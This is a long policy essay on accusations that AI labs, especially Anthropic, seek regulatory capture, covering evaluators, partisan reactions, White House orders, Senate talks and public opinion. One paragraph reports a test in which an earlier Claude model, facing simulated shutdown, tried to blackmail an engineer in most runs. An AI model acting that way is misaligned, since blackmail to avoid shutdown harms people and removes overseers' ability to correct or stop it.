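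Amodei wrote this two months after Erickson and Sacks had criticised him, so he may have been responding to them, and writing an essay is easier than opposing an attractive bill. If Congress offered the labs immunity in return for accepting audits, Anthropic's lobbying would show how much he meant it. He also wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, but American law sometimes makes a manufacturer pay for a defective product even if it was careful. If courts would otherwise apply that stricter rule to AI, a statute based on his wording would be a concession to the labs.

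Liability would not be enough in any case. A start-up worth $50 million cannot pay for a $5 billion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent that disaster than a $50 million one. After human extinction, there would be nobody left to sue. Amodei argues for regulation in addition to liability, and he seems right on this point.

### METR, its donors and Anthropic

Erickson and Sacks also object to the people who might do the evaluating. Amodei cited METR as an example of an embedded evaluator. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. It investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Sacks called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

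The critics allege several connections to Anthropic. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI safety. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who took part in the 2013 conversation with MIRI, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. Erickson's column, which focuses more on publicity, alleges that the first three accounts to spread Coxon's resignation post belonged to people whose groups receive money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund directs donations from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. Coxon had also accepted a scholarship in 2022 from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor. Hot Air goes furthest, claiming that Anthropic and people close to it control all the institutions the regulation would rely on.

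METR says it takes no money from AI companies, as The American Conservative acknowledges, though METR has disclosed that labs have given it free model access and computing credits. A grant from a foundation whose co-founder later joined Anthropic could be a conflict of interest, even though it is not a payment from Anthropic and falls well short of control. An accountant generally may not audit a company in which his wife owns shares, however honest he is, because investors should not have to rely on his honesty. If METR is to report on Anthropic and its competitors under a federal law, the public should know who its donors are and what they own.

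The evidence for an organised campaign is much weaker. Tallinn and Moskovitz were funding AI safety work years before Anthropic existed, so they did not take up the cause to protect their shares. Coxon accused Anthropic itself of gambling with people's lives a few weeks before the company filed for its stock-market listing, and it would be strange for its investors to arrange that. The column also cites a sample of 3,500 accounts that reposted him, of which 76% were foreign, but most X users live outside the United States. It also makes at least one factual error, naming Moskovitz as the leader of Anthropic's first large funding round when the company's 2021 announcement named Tallinn.

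Erickson ends by urging Congress to ask who hired the evaluator. Anthropic's June framework partly addresses this concern. It would bar evaluators from having financial ties to the developer, and a system of ratings and assignments would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. The voluntary arrangements do not work this way. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and will pay it $1 billion over five years. A firm that receives $200 million a year from one client might hesitate to publish bad news about it. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem with the banks that paid them before the 2008 financial crisis.

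Another difficulty is that, according to thezvi, the labs have given evaluators some access, but less than an employee would have, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps a separate one for its own use. An evaluator who sees only what the company selects cannot do much to restrain it, and the evaluator's certificate may reassure customers more than it should. An agency could assign the evaluators, pay them from a levy on all the labs and decide what they may inspect. METR's donors and Accenture's contract would then matter much less, and a lab that wanted compliant evaluators would have good reason to oppose the change.

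## How conservatives and libertarians use the charge

Americans on the right who suspect that Anthropic wants to capture its regulator have drawn different conclusions. Some think Congress should not create a regulator, while others want one that Anthropic cannot influence, or a law that makes the company easier to sue. Some of those who distrust the labs most also think AI could cause a catastrophe.

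### Market conservatives

Amodei's essays of September and November 2026 got a hostile reception in conservative, free-market media. A PJ Media columnist and Erickson, writing in Townhall, attacked the first essay. Wilcox (2026) attacked Anthropic in The Blaze the week after its stock-market debut, and Hot Air (2026) answered the second essay. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) is a short National Review news item about the second essay.

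| | The danger | The companies' motive | The remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJ Media | Grants it | They lose money and need protection from competitors | Some regulation, but no partnership between the labs and Washington |
| Townhall | Sets it aside | They want a barrier that taxpayers pay for | Scrutiny of the evaluators; prefers liability to audits |
| Wilcox | Ridicules the warnings | Anthropic wants to hold back open-weight models | Free-market competition |
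| Hot Air | Sets it aside | Anthropic wants its associates to audit everyone | Rejects a slowdown, because China would not join it |
| Terry | Takes no position | Says only that Amodei wants his own rules to bind all frontier companies | None |

The PJ Media column is the most interesting of these because its author accepts that AI has dangers and that some regulation is justified, though he tells readers to "beware even more a 'partnership' between AI and DC." He argues that the labs' customers can easily leave, and that a company with no hold on its customers will look to the government for one. As evidence, he says Claude learned to imitate his style within minutes from five of his columns, when ChatGPT had needed weeks a year earlier. He also reports an investor's claim that the law firm Latham & Watkins is building its own system from open-weight models on its own servers.

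This gives Anthropic a believable reason to want protection, but most of what Amodei proposed would not provide it. An audit of Anthropic doesn't stop a law firm from switching to Google or from running a model it has already downloaded. Only rules that discouraged developers from publishing new model weights would do much to bring such customers back. The columnist also repeats Andreessen's account of his meetings with Biden officials as fact, though nobody has independently confirmed it.

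Wilcox comes closest to denying the danger. He mocks Anthropic's "relentless, sci-fi warnings", including Amodei's fear that an AI might reach strange conclusions and exterminate humanity. He also cites a test in which an earlier Claude model, facing a simulated shutdown, tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs. He takes this as proof that Anthropic has no business lecturing anyone about responsibility. But the result is also evidence for the warnings he mocks, since the people he calls doomers predicted roughly this behavior. The test was artificial, and a reader could reasonably doubt that it shows much about real use, but that doubt would also weaken it as evidence against Anthropic.

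A passage in Hot Air's column alleges more specifically that draft legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress would define a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 operations, when today's largest models use about 10^27. That threshold would be 1% of the computing used to train the largest models and a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York laws. If this is accurate, the draft could reach companies well behind the leaders, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's assurance that the rules he supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. The harm to smaller companies would depend on what the draft requires at that level and whether it exempts companies with little revenue.

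The column's argument about China supports the charge less. It says that a Chinese model released in November came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index, and that Chinese open-weight models can be 30 times cheaper than American ones. These are good reasons to doubt that a purely American slowdown would work, but they would be equally good if Amodei were entirely honest. Cheap Chinese models also make a cartel harder to sustain, because American labs could hardly raise prices while customers had that alternative. Hot Air answers that the labs will get those models banned too.

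### Libertarians

Libertarians usually object to a powerful regulator whether or not they trust the companies it would regulate. When Altman proposed licensing in 2023, Ronald Bailey of the libertarian magazine Reason compared the proposed agency to the Food and Drug Administration. Libertarians have long blamed the FDA's slow approvals for keeping useful drugs from patients, and they could make the same objection to an AI agency even if no lab had asked for one.

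In a 2023 paper on existential risk and the global governance of AI, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, took the subject seriously but argued that a worldwide system of control would be unworkable and could itself become a grave danger. In 2024 he proposed a "learning period" during which states would hold off on AI laws, which Republicans in Congress turned into the ten-year moratorium of 2025. He prefers to apply existing law to harmful uses of AI and leave development alone.

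Ball doubts that this is enough. His 2025 paper, written partly at the free-market Mercatus Center, accepts far more of the danger than any of the conservative columns do. He writes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, and will probably never solve these problems perfectly. Because software can be copied without limit, an attack that works once can quickly overwhelm a society's defences. He cites John Stuart Mill, Friedrich Hayek and Robert Nozick to argue that free societies have a legitimate interest in preventing catastrophic misuse of a very new technology.

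Ball proposed his private certifiers as a way to govern AI without a central agency. The government would authorise and oversee them, but they would compete on cost, technical standards and checking methods, so no single regulator would control the industry. He would also regulate companies instead of individual models, which developers now update almost weekly. A rule for companies could cover their research practices and the models they use only internally.

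Competition between certifiers makes it harder for a lab to capture all of them, but it also gives each certifier a reason to be lenient, since a developer can take its business elsewhere. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this leniency, and its protection from lawsuits does not cover civil-rights or consumer-protection claims. A libertarian like Dickinson, who would rely on the courts, could still object that the plan weakens lawsuits, the one check that does not need a regulator.

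Libertarians are therefore divided over liability as well as the danger. Ball has since moved further from the usual libertarian position. In 2025 his scheme was voluntary, but by 2026 he and Buchanan wanted Congress to require audits.

### Populists and religious conservatives

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, used the theory of capture against the labs before Andreessen did. At the hearing in May 2023 where Altman asked for a licensing agency, Hawley told the witnesses that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to regulate. He suggested letting people sue the companies instead. Four months later he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, nevertheless proposed a licensing body for advanced AI. Their outline called for strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, to reduce the risk of capture.

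Hawley's later bills combined both approaches. In 2025 he and Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to put their most advanced systems through a federal testing programme before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing. With the Democrat Dick Durbin, he proposed letting people sue over defective AI systems as they can over other products. He evidently thinks the answer to capture is to design a regulator carefully and also let juries punish companies. Sacks could object that any agency can be captured, whatever its founding rules say, but it would be hard to argue that Hawley's bills favour OpenAI.

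Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, went further in October 2025, when he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports that Bannon and Bernie Sanders were both due at a Washington gathering called the Pro-Human Assembly in September 2026, the day after Trump rejected new guardrails. A ban would stop the labs from building what they most want to build, so Bannon's support for one cannot easily serve their interests. It also separates him from Amodei, who opposes a ban.

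Many religious conservatives worry most about what AI does to children and families, and less about extinction, if they mention it at all. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank concerned with marriage and child-rearing, opposed the 2025 moratorium because it would have stopped states from protecting children from AI companions and similar products. On this view, a company has captured the government when it gets Congress to cancel state laws. This complaint is close to that of the left-wing critics and the opposite of what Sacks alleges.

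Bannon, Hawley and the institute agree with Sacks that the companies are untrustworthy, and conclude that the companies need more supervision. The charge of capture therefore does not by itself make a conservative oppose regulation, but it tends to have that effect on people who already distrust federal agencies more than they distrust large companies.

### Sacks and the orders of 2025 and 2026

A politician who repeats the charge may have been persuaded by it, or may want a respectable reason for a decision he would have made anyway. Telling the two apart requires evidence of who spoke to whom and what they argued.

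There is good evidence that Sacks influenced policy on preemption. Two months after he blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy", Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and directing Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to draft a federal law that would override many of them. One reason given in the order was that fifty different sets of rules would be especially hard on start-ups, which is the effect version of the charge. The order also included the complaint that states were forcing ideological bias into AI models. Both arguments match Sacks's own, though Republicans in Congress had been trying to block state laws months before he attacked Anthropic.

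The White House did not apply this policy consistently. According to Semafor's *Musk, Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*, it later gave OpenAI its approval to seek regulation in the states. Because OpenAI is itself a frontier lab, this suggests that the administration's main concern was not that such a lab might use state laws to shut out start-ups.

Sacks's best-documented intervention came in May 2026, two months after he had stepped down as AI adviser. The White House had prepared an order under which companies would voluntarily give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 90 days before release. The draft said that it created no licence or approval requirement. Trump cancelled the signing a few hours before the ceremony. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, told others that Sacks had persuaded him in a last-minute call, according to Mint's *Inside the White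 House tussle to sway Trump on AI*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report.

It is less certain whether Musk and Zuckerberg also lobbied Trump. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* relays reports that they did, but Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* says both sides deny it. Musk said that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg.

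By these accounts, Sacks warned that a voluntary review could become mandatory in practice, that future administrations could abuse it, and that it would slow American companies in their race with China. The reports do not say that he accused the labs of seeking a cartel. So Sacks influenced the decision, but there is no good evidence that the charge of capture influenced it. An unnamed official told Axios that the order was just something the "doomers" wanted. That remark dismisses the people who are afraid, but it does not accuse any company of profiting from their fear.

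Trump signed a lighter order on 2 June, with a voluntary 30-day review. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling it the AI industry's "latest victory" against heavier oversight. OpenAI had supported the original order, but other companies had asked for a review of only 14 days. If those companies were trying to capture the regulator, they were doing it by seeking weaker oversight, as critics on the left describe.

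Ten days later, the Commerce Department went much further than the cancelled order had allowed. According to Freedom Bunker (2026), it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone. The company says it had about 90 minutes' warning. Sacks defended the government's position the day after the ban. Access returned about three weeks later, once Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. In practice, the administration had required approval for a model already on sale, without the published standards or defined procedure that Amodei's plan would require.

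### From "no guardrails" to the White House accord

Some members of the administration wanted a permanent regulator. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried that AI could attack the banking system, and he helped plan a body that would have tested AI models for safety. Its design was based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision.

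In a phone call with Trump in August, Zuckerberg objected to the president's plan for an AI regulator, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. He argued that the people appointed to the body should share Trump's light-touch approach, but did not ask him to drop the plan. Choosing one's own regulators is a clear example of capture, though this account comes from a single unnamed official.

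By mid-September the plan had disappeared. *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026) connects its disappearance with separate calls to the White House the week before by Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The timing suggests that the calls ended the plan but does not prove it. Musk also publicly backed Amodei's call for a slowdown around the same time, so either his position was complicated or he wanted a slowdown without a regulator.

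Trump rejected new rules on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. According to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. He also mocked Amodei for posing as a "perfect little angel". Trump clearly doubts Amodei's sincerity, but these remarks don't include the economic argument about barriers to start-ups. A president who thinks a slowdown would hand China the lead would oppose it even if he believed the lab leaders were sincere.

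Vice President Vance came closer to making the charge on the same day. According to CBS News, he said that AI obviously has risks, but that it felt "a little bit weird" for so many frontier companies to beg for regulation, which reminded him of a Trojan horse. The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* takes him to mean that large companies want an advantage over their competitors. This is probably right, though Vance didn't say what hidden purpose he suspected. Eleven months earlier, Sacks had publicly accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. That could explain Vance's remark, but so could years of conservative complaints about big companies, and nobody has reported a conversation between the two men about it.

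Fifteen days later, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company promised:

- internal controls to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and to stop them from hacking other systems
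- an internal team to make sure that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them
- an independent committee of the board to oversee all of this

The Western Journal, a conservative site, presented the White House's accord with the AI industry as a way to avoid heavy regulation while protecting Americans from "artificial intelligence going rogue". It treated the danger as real and the voluntary accord as sufficient to address it. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

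Two weeks after Vance's warning about a Trojan horse, the White House had adopted a mild version of something the labs had asked for. The accord includes outside evaluators, which Amodei had proposed and Sacks had attacked. The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices, which Sacks would probably have cited as evidence of a cartel if they had arranged the meetings without the government.

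The accord creates no barrier for start-ups, because it applies only to the six companies and is not legally enforceable even against them. But it lets the largest companies write standards that Congress could later impose on everyone, and according to its text, it may make sense to turn the commitments into law as the technology develops. Citing one unnamed source, Gold (2026) reports in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* that Zuckerberg began thinking about what became the accord at a White House state dinner the week before. If that is correct, one of the companies helped design its own supervision. Wei and colleagues would count this as capture only if the result was also bad for the public, which depends on whether voluntary audits work as well as compulsory ones would have.

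On 4 October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

### The Senate talks

While Trump was rejecting new rules, two senior Republicans, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, were negotiating a bill to regulate advanced AI with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Under the plan, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design them to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. States could not enforce their own laws on certain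 risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

Cruz's involvement is striking because in 2025 he had invited Altman to explain to the Senate why an approval requirement would be disastrous, and had championed the moratorium on state laws. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported Thune's argument in September that Congress could deal with the gravest threats without harming America's position in the AI race. Both Republicans had ample opportunity to hear the charge, but they were still prepared to consider a power that Sacks regards as a route to capture.

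The draft would have met several of the accusers' objections. The commerce secretary could have sent government auditors into the companies, which would have made METR's donors less important. Court review would have given companies some protection from biased officials. The draft covered only the most advanced models, which would have spared most start-ups, and preemption would have given the industry the single set of rules it wanted. But there is no evidence that the negotiators chose these features in response to the charge, and most are common in American regulatory law.

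The talks stalled before the election. Cruz said that the two parties did not yet agree on the bill, that his committee could not take it up until after the election, and that he was frustrated by this (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Nothing suggests that accusations of capture caused the delay.

The Democrats then won both houses of Congress. Cruz still hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. In the House, the Republican Nathaniel Moran had already proposed an AI Kill Switch Act with the Democrat Ted Lieu, which would let the homeland security secretary order a company to restrict or shut down an AI product. In November, Moran became a co-chair of a new cross-party caucus on AI safety.

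Preemption, the question of whether federal rules should replace state ones, remains a major obstacle. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Democrat Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted the changes. Lawmakers still had not agreed on preemption in early December, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

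Republican opinion will matter even though the Democrats have the majority, because Trump can veto a bill. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives would have to join the Democrats. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a budget or defence bill that Trump would find hard to veto.

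### Sacks turns from cartels to censorship

Four days after the election, Sacks predicted on the All-In podcast that Democrats would create a federal department of AI and require its approval for every frontier model. He said the department would withhold approval until companies dealt with "disinformation" and dissent, as he says the government pressed social media companies to do during the Covid pandemic. Freedom Bunker quotes him describing the result as "a surveillance and censorship state that's turbocharged by superintelligence".

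Sacks had changed his emphasis more than his beliefs. As Trump's adviser, he had complained in December 2025 that Democratic states were trying to put "woke ideology" into AI models, and in May he reportedly feared that a later administration would abuse the review of models. But in September he mainly blamed Amodei and Altman, whom he accused of wanting a regulator that would protect them. In November he blamed Democratic politicians instead, and portrayed the labs as companies that a regulator would bully.

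Both dangers could exist at once, as they do in Andreessen's account of his meetings with Biden officials. The censorship argument doesn't depend on the labs' motives. It would be just as strong if Amodei opposed all regulation, so evidence that he is sincere, or that a bill spares start-ups, doesn't answer it. It may also appeal to conservatives who care little about competition between AI companies but remember what happened to social media posts about Covid.

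Sacks has some evidence for his fear. In September 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, told a House committee that the Biden administration's pressure over content had been "unacceptable and wrong". His prediction of a powerful new agency is also plausible. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who won a Senate seat in Michigan, campaigned for a cabinet-level body that could inspect labs, block releases and order a shutdown.

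Sacks did not show that such an agency would judge political speech. The Senate negotiators were discussing catastrophic risks such as biological and nuclear weapons, and Trahan wants independent experts to test models against safety standards. A future official might interpret "safety" to cover opinions he disliked, but a court could stop him if the law listed the permitted grounds for blocking a model and excluded political content. The First Amendment would also be an obstacle.

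In July 2025 President Trump signed an order to stop the federal government from using AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). The order covers only the government's own use of models, which is much less serious than a power to block a model's release. But it requires officials to decide which models are politically biased, and Sacks was the president's AI adviser at the time.

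## Whether the charge changes what voters believe

Sacks didn't need voters to agree with him when he persuaded Trump to cancel the executive order in May. Voters matter more for a bill in Congress, because members have to win re-election, and by September both Trump and Vance were giving the public reasons to suspect the labs. That suspicion could weaken a warning in three ways. Voters may give the warning less weight because the speaker seems to have an interest in it (source discounting), doubt the danger because they dislike the remedy (solution aversion), or follow a politician they trust without thinking much about the danger or the remedy. Researchers have experimental evidence for each, mostly from studies of pollution, climate change and welfare.

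### Doubting the speaker

In 1978 the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken had university students read a speech in which a politician accused a company of polluting a river. Some had learned beforehand that he was an environmentalist or was addressing environmentalists. Others had learned that he favoured business or was addressing the company's supporters. The speech was more persuasive to students who had expected him to take the company's side, apparently because they reasoned that he would have accused the company only if the facts compelled him to.

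Eagly and her colleagues distinguished two kinds of bias. A speaker with a reporting bias knows the truth but won't tell it to this audience. A speaker with a knowledge bias says what he believes, but his background has given him a slanted view of the evidence. The insincerity version of the charge alleges a reporting bias. The exploitation version is closer to a knowledge bias, since a lab chief may honestly believe whatever suits his company. The speech was less persuasive when listeners expected either bias, so accusers may be able to weaken Amodei's warnings without convincing anyone that he is lying.

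Discounting a lab chief's warning should, on its own, only remove what the warning added to a voter's estimate of the danger. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10% chance the danger is real. She then hears a warning from a lab chief who she thinks is nine times as likely to give it if the danger is real as if it isn't. Her estimate should rise to 50%. If Sacks convinces her that the lab chief would say the same thing either way, her estimate should fall back to 10% but no lower, and she has no new reason to ignore Hinton. Real people don't revise their beliefs this neatly.

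The same reasoning also helps the labs, because a warning should gain credibility when it seems to go against the speaker's interests. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found in 1966 that a convicted criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that courts should have less power, but was very persuasive when he argued that they should have more. An AI executive who asks for slower development looks a little like the criminal arguing for more powerful courts. Accusers who allege regulatory capture take away this credibility by explaining how the warning could serve the executive's interests after all.

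Some evidence suggests that a visible sacrifice would help. In August 2026, Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that studies how companies behave, found that 55% of Americans and 72% of people who use AI every day said a pause would increase their trust in AI models. But people are not very good at predicting what would change their minds, and trusting a model is different from believing its maker's warnings. Even a large personal sacrifice doesn't convince everyone. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish news report, notes that Coxon insisted his resignation post was not a marketing ploy and that some commentators did not believe him.

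The effect of an accusation may also wear off. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students identical articles under different names. One, on whether an atomic submarine was practical, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Immediately after reading, a net 23% of opinions had moved towards the article's position when the source was trusted, and about 7% when it was not. A month later the difference had disappeared. One explanation is that readers who suspect a writer's motives discount the article at first, then remember what it said after they have forgotten who wrote it.

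In a 2004 review of such experiments, Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found that this recovery was stronger when people learned of the source's faults after reading the message. Voters usually hear the charge after the warning, since Amodei publishes an essay and Sacks answers it the next day. But Sacks repeats the charge the next month, while students in the laboratory heard about Pravda only once, so the recovery may be weaker among voters.

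The charge's effect also depends on how much attention voters pay to AI. Chaiken (1980) found that when a subject matters little to people personally, they are more likely to rely on something easier to judge, such as who is speaking, instead of working through the argument. AI seems to be such a subject for most voters. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled between 29 May and 3 June 2026 thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely ranked at least two other issues above AI. People who give AI so little thought are the most likely to let a one-line accusation decide what they believe about it.

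Yet *The persuasive effects of source credibility* (Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt, 1978) found that high credibility could make a speaker more persuasive, less persuasive or neither, depending on what the audience already thought. A less credible source could be more persuasive to people who already agreed, apparently because they came up with supporting arguments of their own. Most Americans already worry about AI, so the labs' poor reputation may weaken their warnings less than one would expect.

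### Disliking the remedy

Solution aversion, unlike source discounting, can explain why someone would reject a warning from Hinton, because it depends on what the listener thinks will follow if the warning is true.

The idea comes from *Solution Aversion* (2014), by Campbell and Kay, two psychologists at Duke University. Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014) describes their best-known experiment. Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit this century, along with a proposed remedy. Among Republicans, 22% believed temperatures would rise at least that much when the remedy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, compared with 55% when it was free-market innovation in green technology. The remedy made no difference to what the Democrats believed.

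The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, describes an experiment in which participants read one of two similar speeches. In one, the United States would help to stop climate change by leading the world in green technology, and in the other by leading it in restrictive emissions policies. Republicans who read the technology speech were more willing to accept that humans were causing the warming than Republicans who read the emissions speech.

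A gap of 33 points is very large for a change of this kind, and the samples were small. Duke reports between 120 and 188 participants for each experiment. If 60 of 120 participants were Republicans, and half of them read each speech, the gap would have a margin of error of about 23 points, so the true effect could easily be a third of the published one.

Later work supports a smaller effect. In 2015 Dan Kahan and colleagues reported results from about 3,000 people in the United States and England. Those who first read about geoengineering (large technical interventions in the climate) divided less along cultural lines over a climate study than those who first read about limits on emissions. Malcolm Fairbrother ran a similar test in Britain and reported in 2016 that most people's trust in climate science did not change, though it rose among some conservatives.

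Solution aversion is not limited to Republicans. In another experiment by Campbell and Kay, supporters of gun control played down the frequency of violent burglaries when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

If this holds for AI, a conservative who hears about loss of control alongside a proposal for a new federal agency will doubt the danger more than one who hears about it alongside lawsuits or Ball's private certifiers. The charge of capture could increase that doubt. A voter who dislikes federal approval presumably dislikes it even more if he thinks Anthropic wrote the rules, and the danger may then seem less plausible to him no matter who warns of it. But there are exceptions, such as the PJ Media columnist who accepts the danger but warns against the remedy. People can evidently judge a problem separately from its remedy if they care enough about the subject.

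### Following the party

A Republican might also dismiss the warnings because Trump does, without having heard of regulatory capture at all.

In a 2003 study of party influence, Geoffrey Cohen asked liberal and conservative students to judge a welfare policy that was either more generous or harsher than any real one. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous policy and conservatives the harsh one. When Cohen told students which party supported the policy, they mostly sided with their own party, even if that meant liberals backing the harsh policy or conservatives the generous one. They generally denied that the party's position had influenced them.

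Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope ran a version that bears more directly on AI, because the cue came from Trump. He had taken both liberal and conservative positions on issues such as the minimum wage. In a 2017 survey of about 1,300 Americans, they told some respondents about his liberal position and others about his conservative one. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he held. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to follow him.

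Such experiments tend to exaggerate the effect of party labels, because respondents often learn little about the policy except who supports it. John Bullock found in 2011 that when people also read a decent description of a policy, its content affected their opinions at least as much as the party label did.

Trump has given a clear cue on AI by calling the fears a hoax, according to Interia. But Republicans have heard other cues from Bannon, Hawley, Thune and Cruz, and these may be unusually persuasive because they come from an unexpected side. When Adam Berinsky tested ways to correct the false rumour that Barack Obama's health law would create "death panels", a correction from a Republican politician worked best. By analogy, an extinction warning from Thune should persuade Republicans more than the same warning from Amodei, and the charge of capture hardly applies to Thune.

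If party cues are strong, Republicans should have become less worried than Democrats after Trump's remarks in mid-September, with the biggest change among his admirers. Source discounting predicts no such partisan split unless Republicans heard the accusation more often or found it more believable.

### Opinion by party in 2026

In July, before the Hugging Face attack was widely known, Republicans and Democrats were almost equally worried about AI. University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers (2026) found that 84.2% of Republicans, 85.2% of Democrats and 86.8% of independents thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society.

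Two later polls asked about extinction or the speed of AI development. Public First, a London research firm, conducted one for Politico, surveying 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks down the results by 2024 presidential vote. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC conducted the other, which the Los Angeles Times reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

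| Opinion | Republicans or Trump voters | Democrats or Harris voters | All adults | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, or almost certainly will | 61% | 72% | 63% | Blaze Media |
| AI development should pause to reduce the risks | 44% | 58% | 48% | Blaze Media |
| AI development should continue | 40% | 28% | 31% | Blaze Media |
| AI is developing too fast | About half | About three-quarters | 64% | Los Angeles Times |

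Blaze Media, a conservative outlet, emphasised how closely Harris and Trump voters agreed. That is fair for the most extreme answer, since 17% of each group thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. But 26% of Harris voters saw a "significant" risk, against 17% of Trump voters. The 11-point gap on the danger is nearly as large as the 14-point gap on a pause, so the two groups differ over the danger as well as the remedy.

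The polls are weak evidence that Trump or Sacks caused the gap. In 2023, a poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. In Public First's September 2026 survey, Trump voters were the less worried group. But the questions differed, and someone can think that AI "could eventually" be a threat and still rate the risk as small. Public First also began its survey the day after Amodei's essay and finished the day after Trump rejected new guardrails, so many respondents would have answered before they heard what Trump thought.

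CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, after Trump's remarks. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and opinions did not closely follow party lines. If Trump's remarks had sharply divided the public, this poll would probably have shown it. In the AP poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, which suggests another limit on his influence.

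The parties agree more about the government's basic task. In the AP poll, about eight in ten adults, including majorities of both Republicans and Democrats, said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control. That was fairly easy to agree with, because the question mentioned no agency, cost or penalty, which are what Republicans in the Duke experiment disliked. The poll result is therefore weak evidence that Republicans would support pre-release approval.

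Republicans don't seem to be the party that distrusts AI companies most, either. In its annual survey with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that Republicans were the most likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, although the share who did had fallen from 41% to 35%. The drop may reflect Republican officials' attacks on Anthropic that year, but Americans in general also soured on AI, with the share who think it does more harm than good rising from 31% to 39%. The question about trust also covers every business that uses AI, including banks and supermarkets, while the charge is about a few companies that build it.

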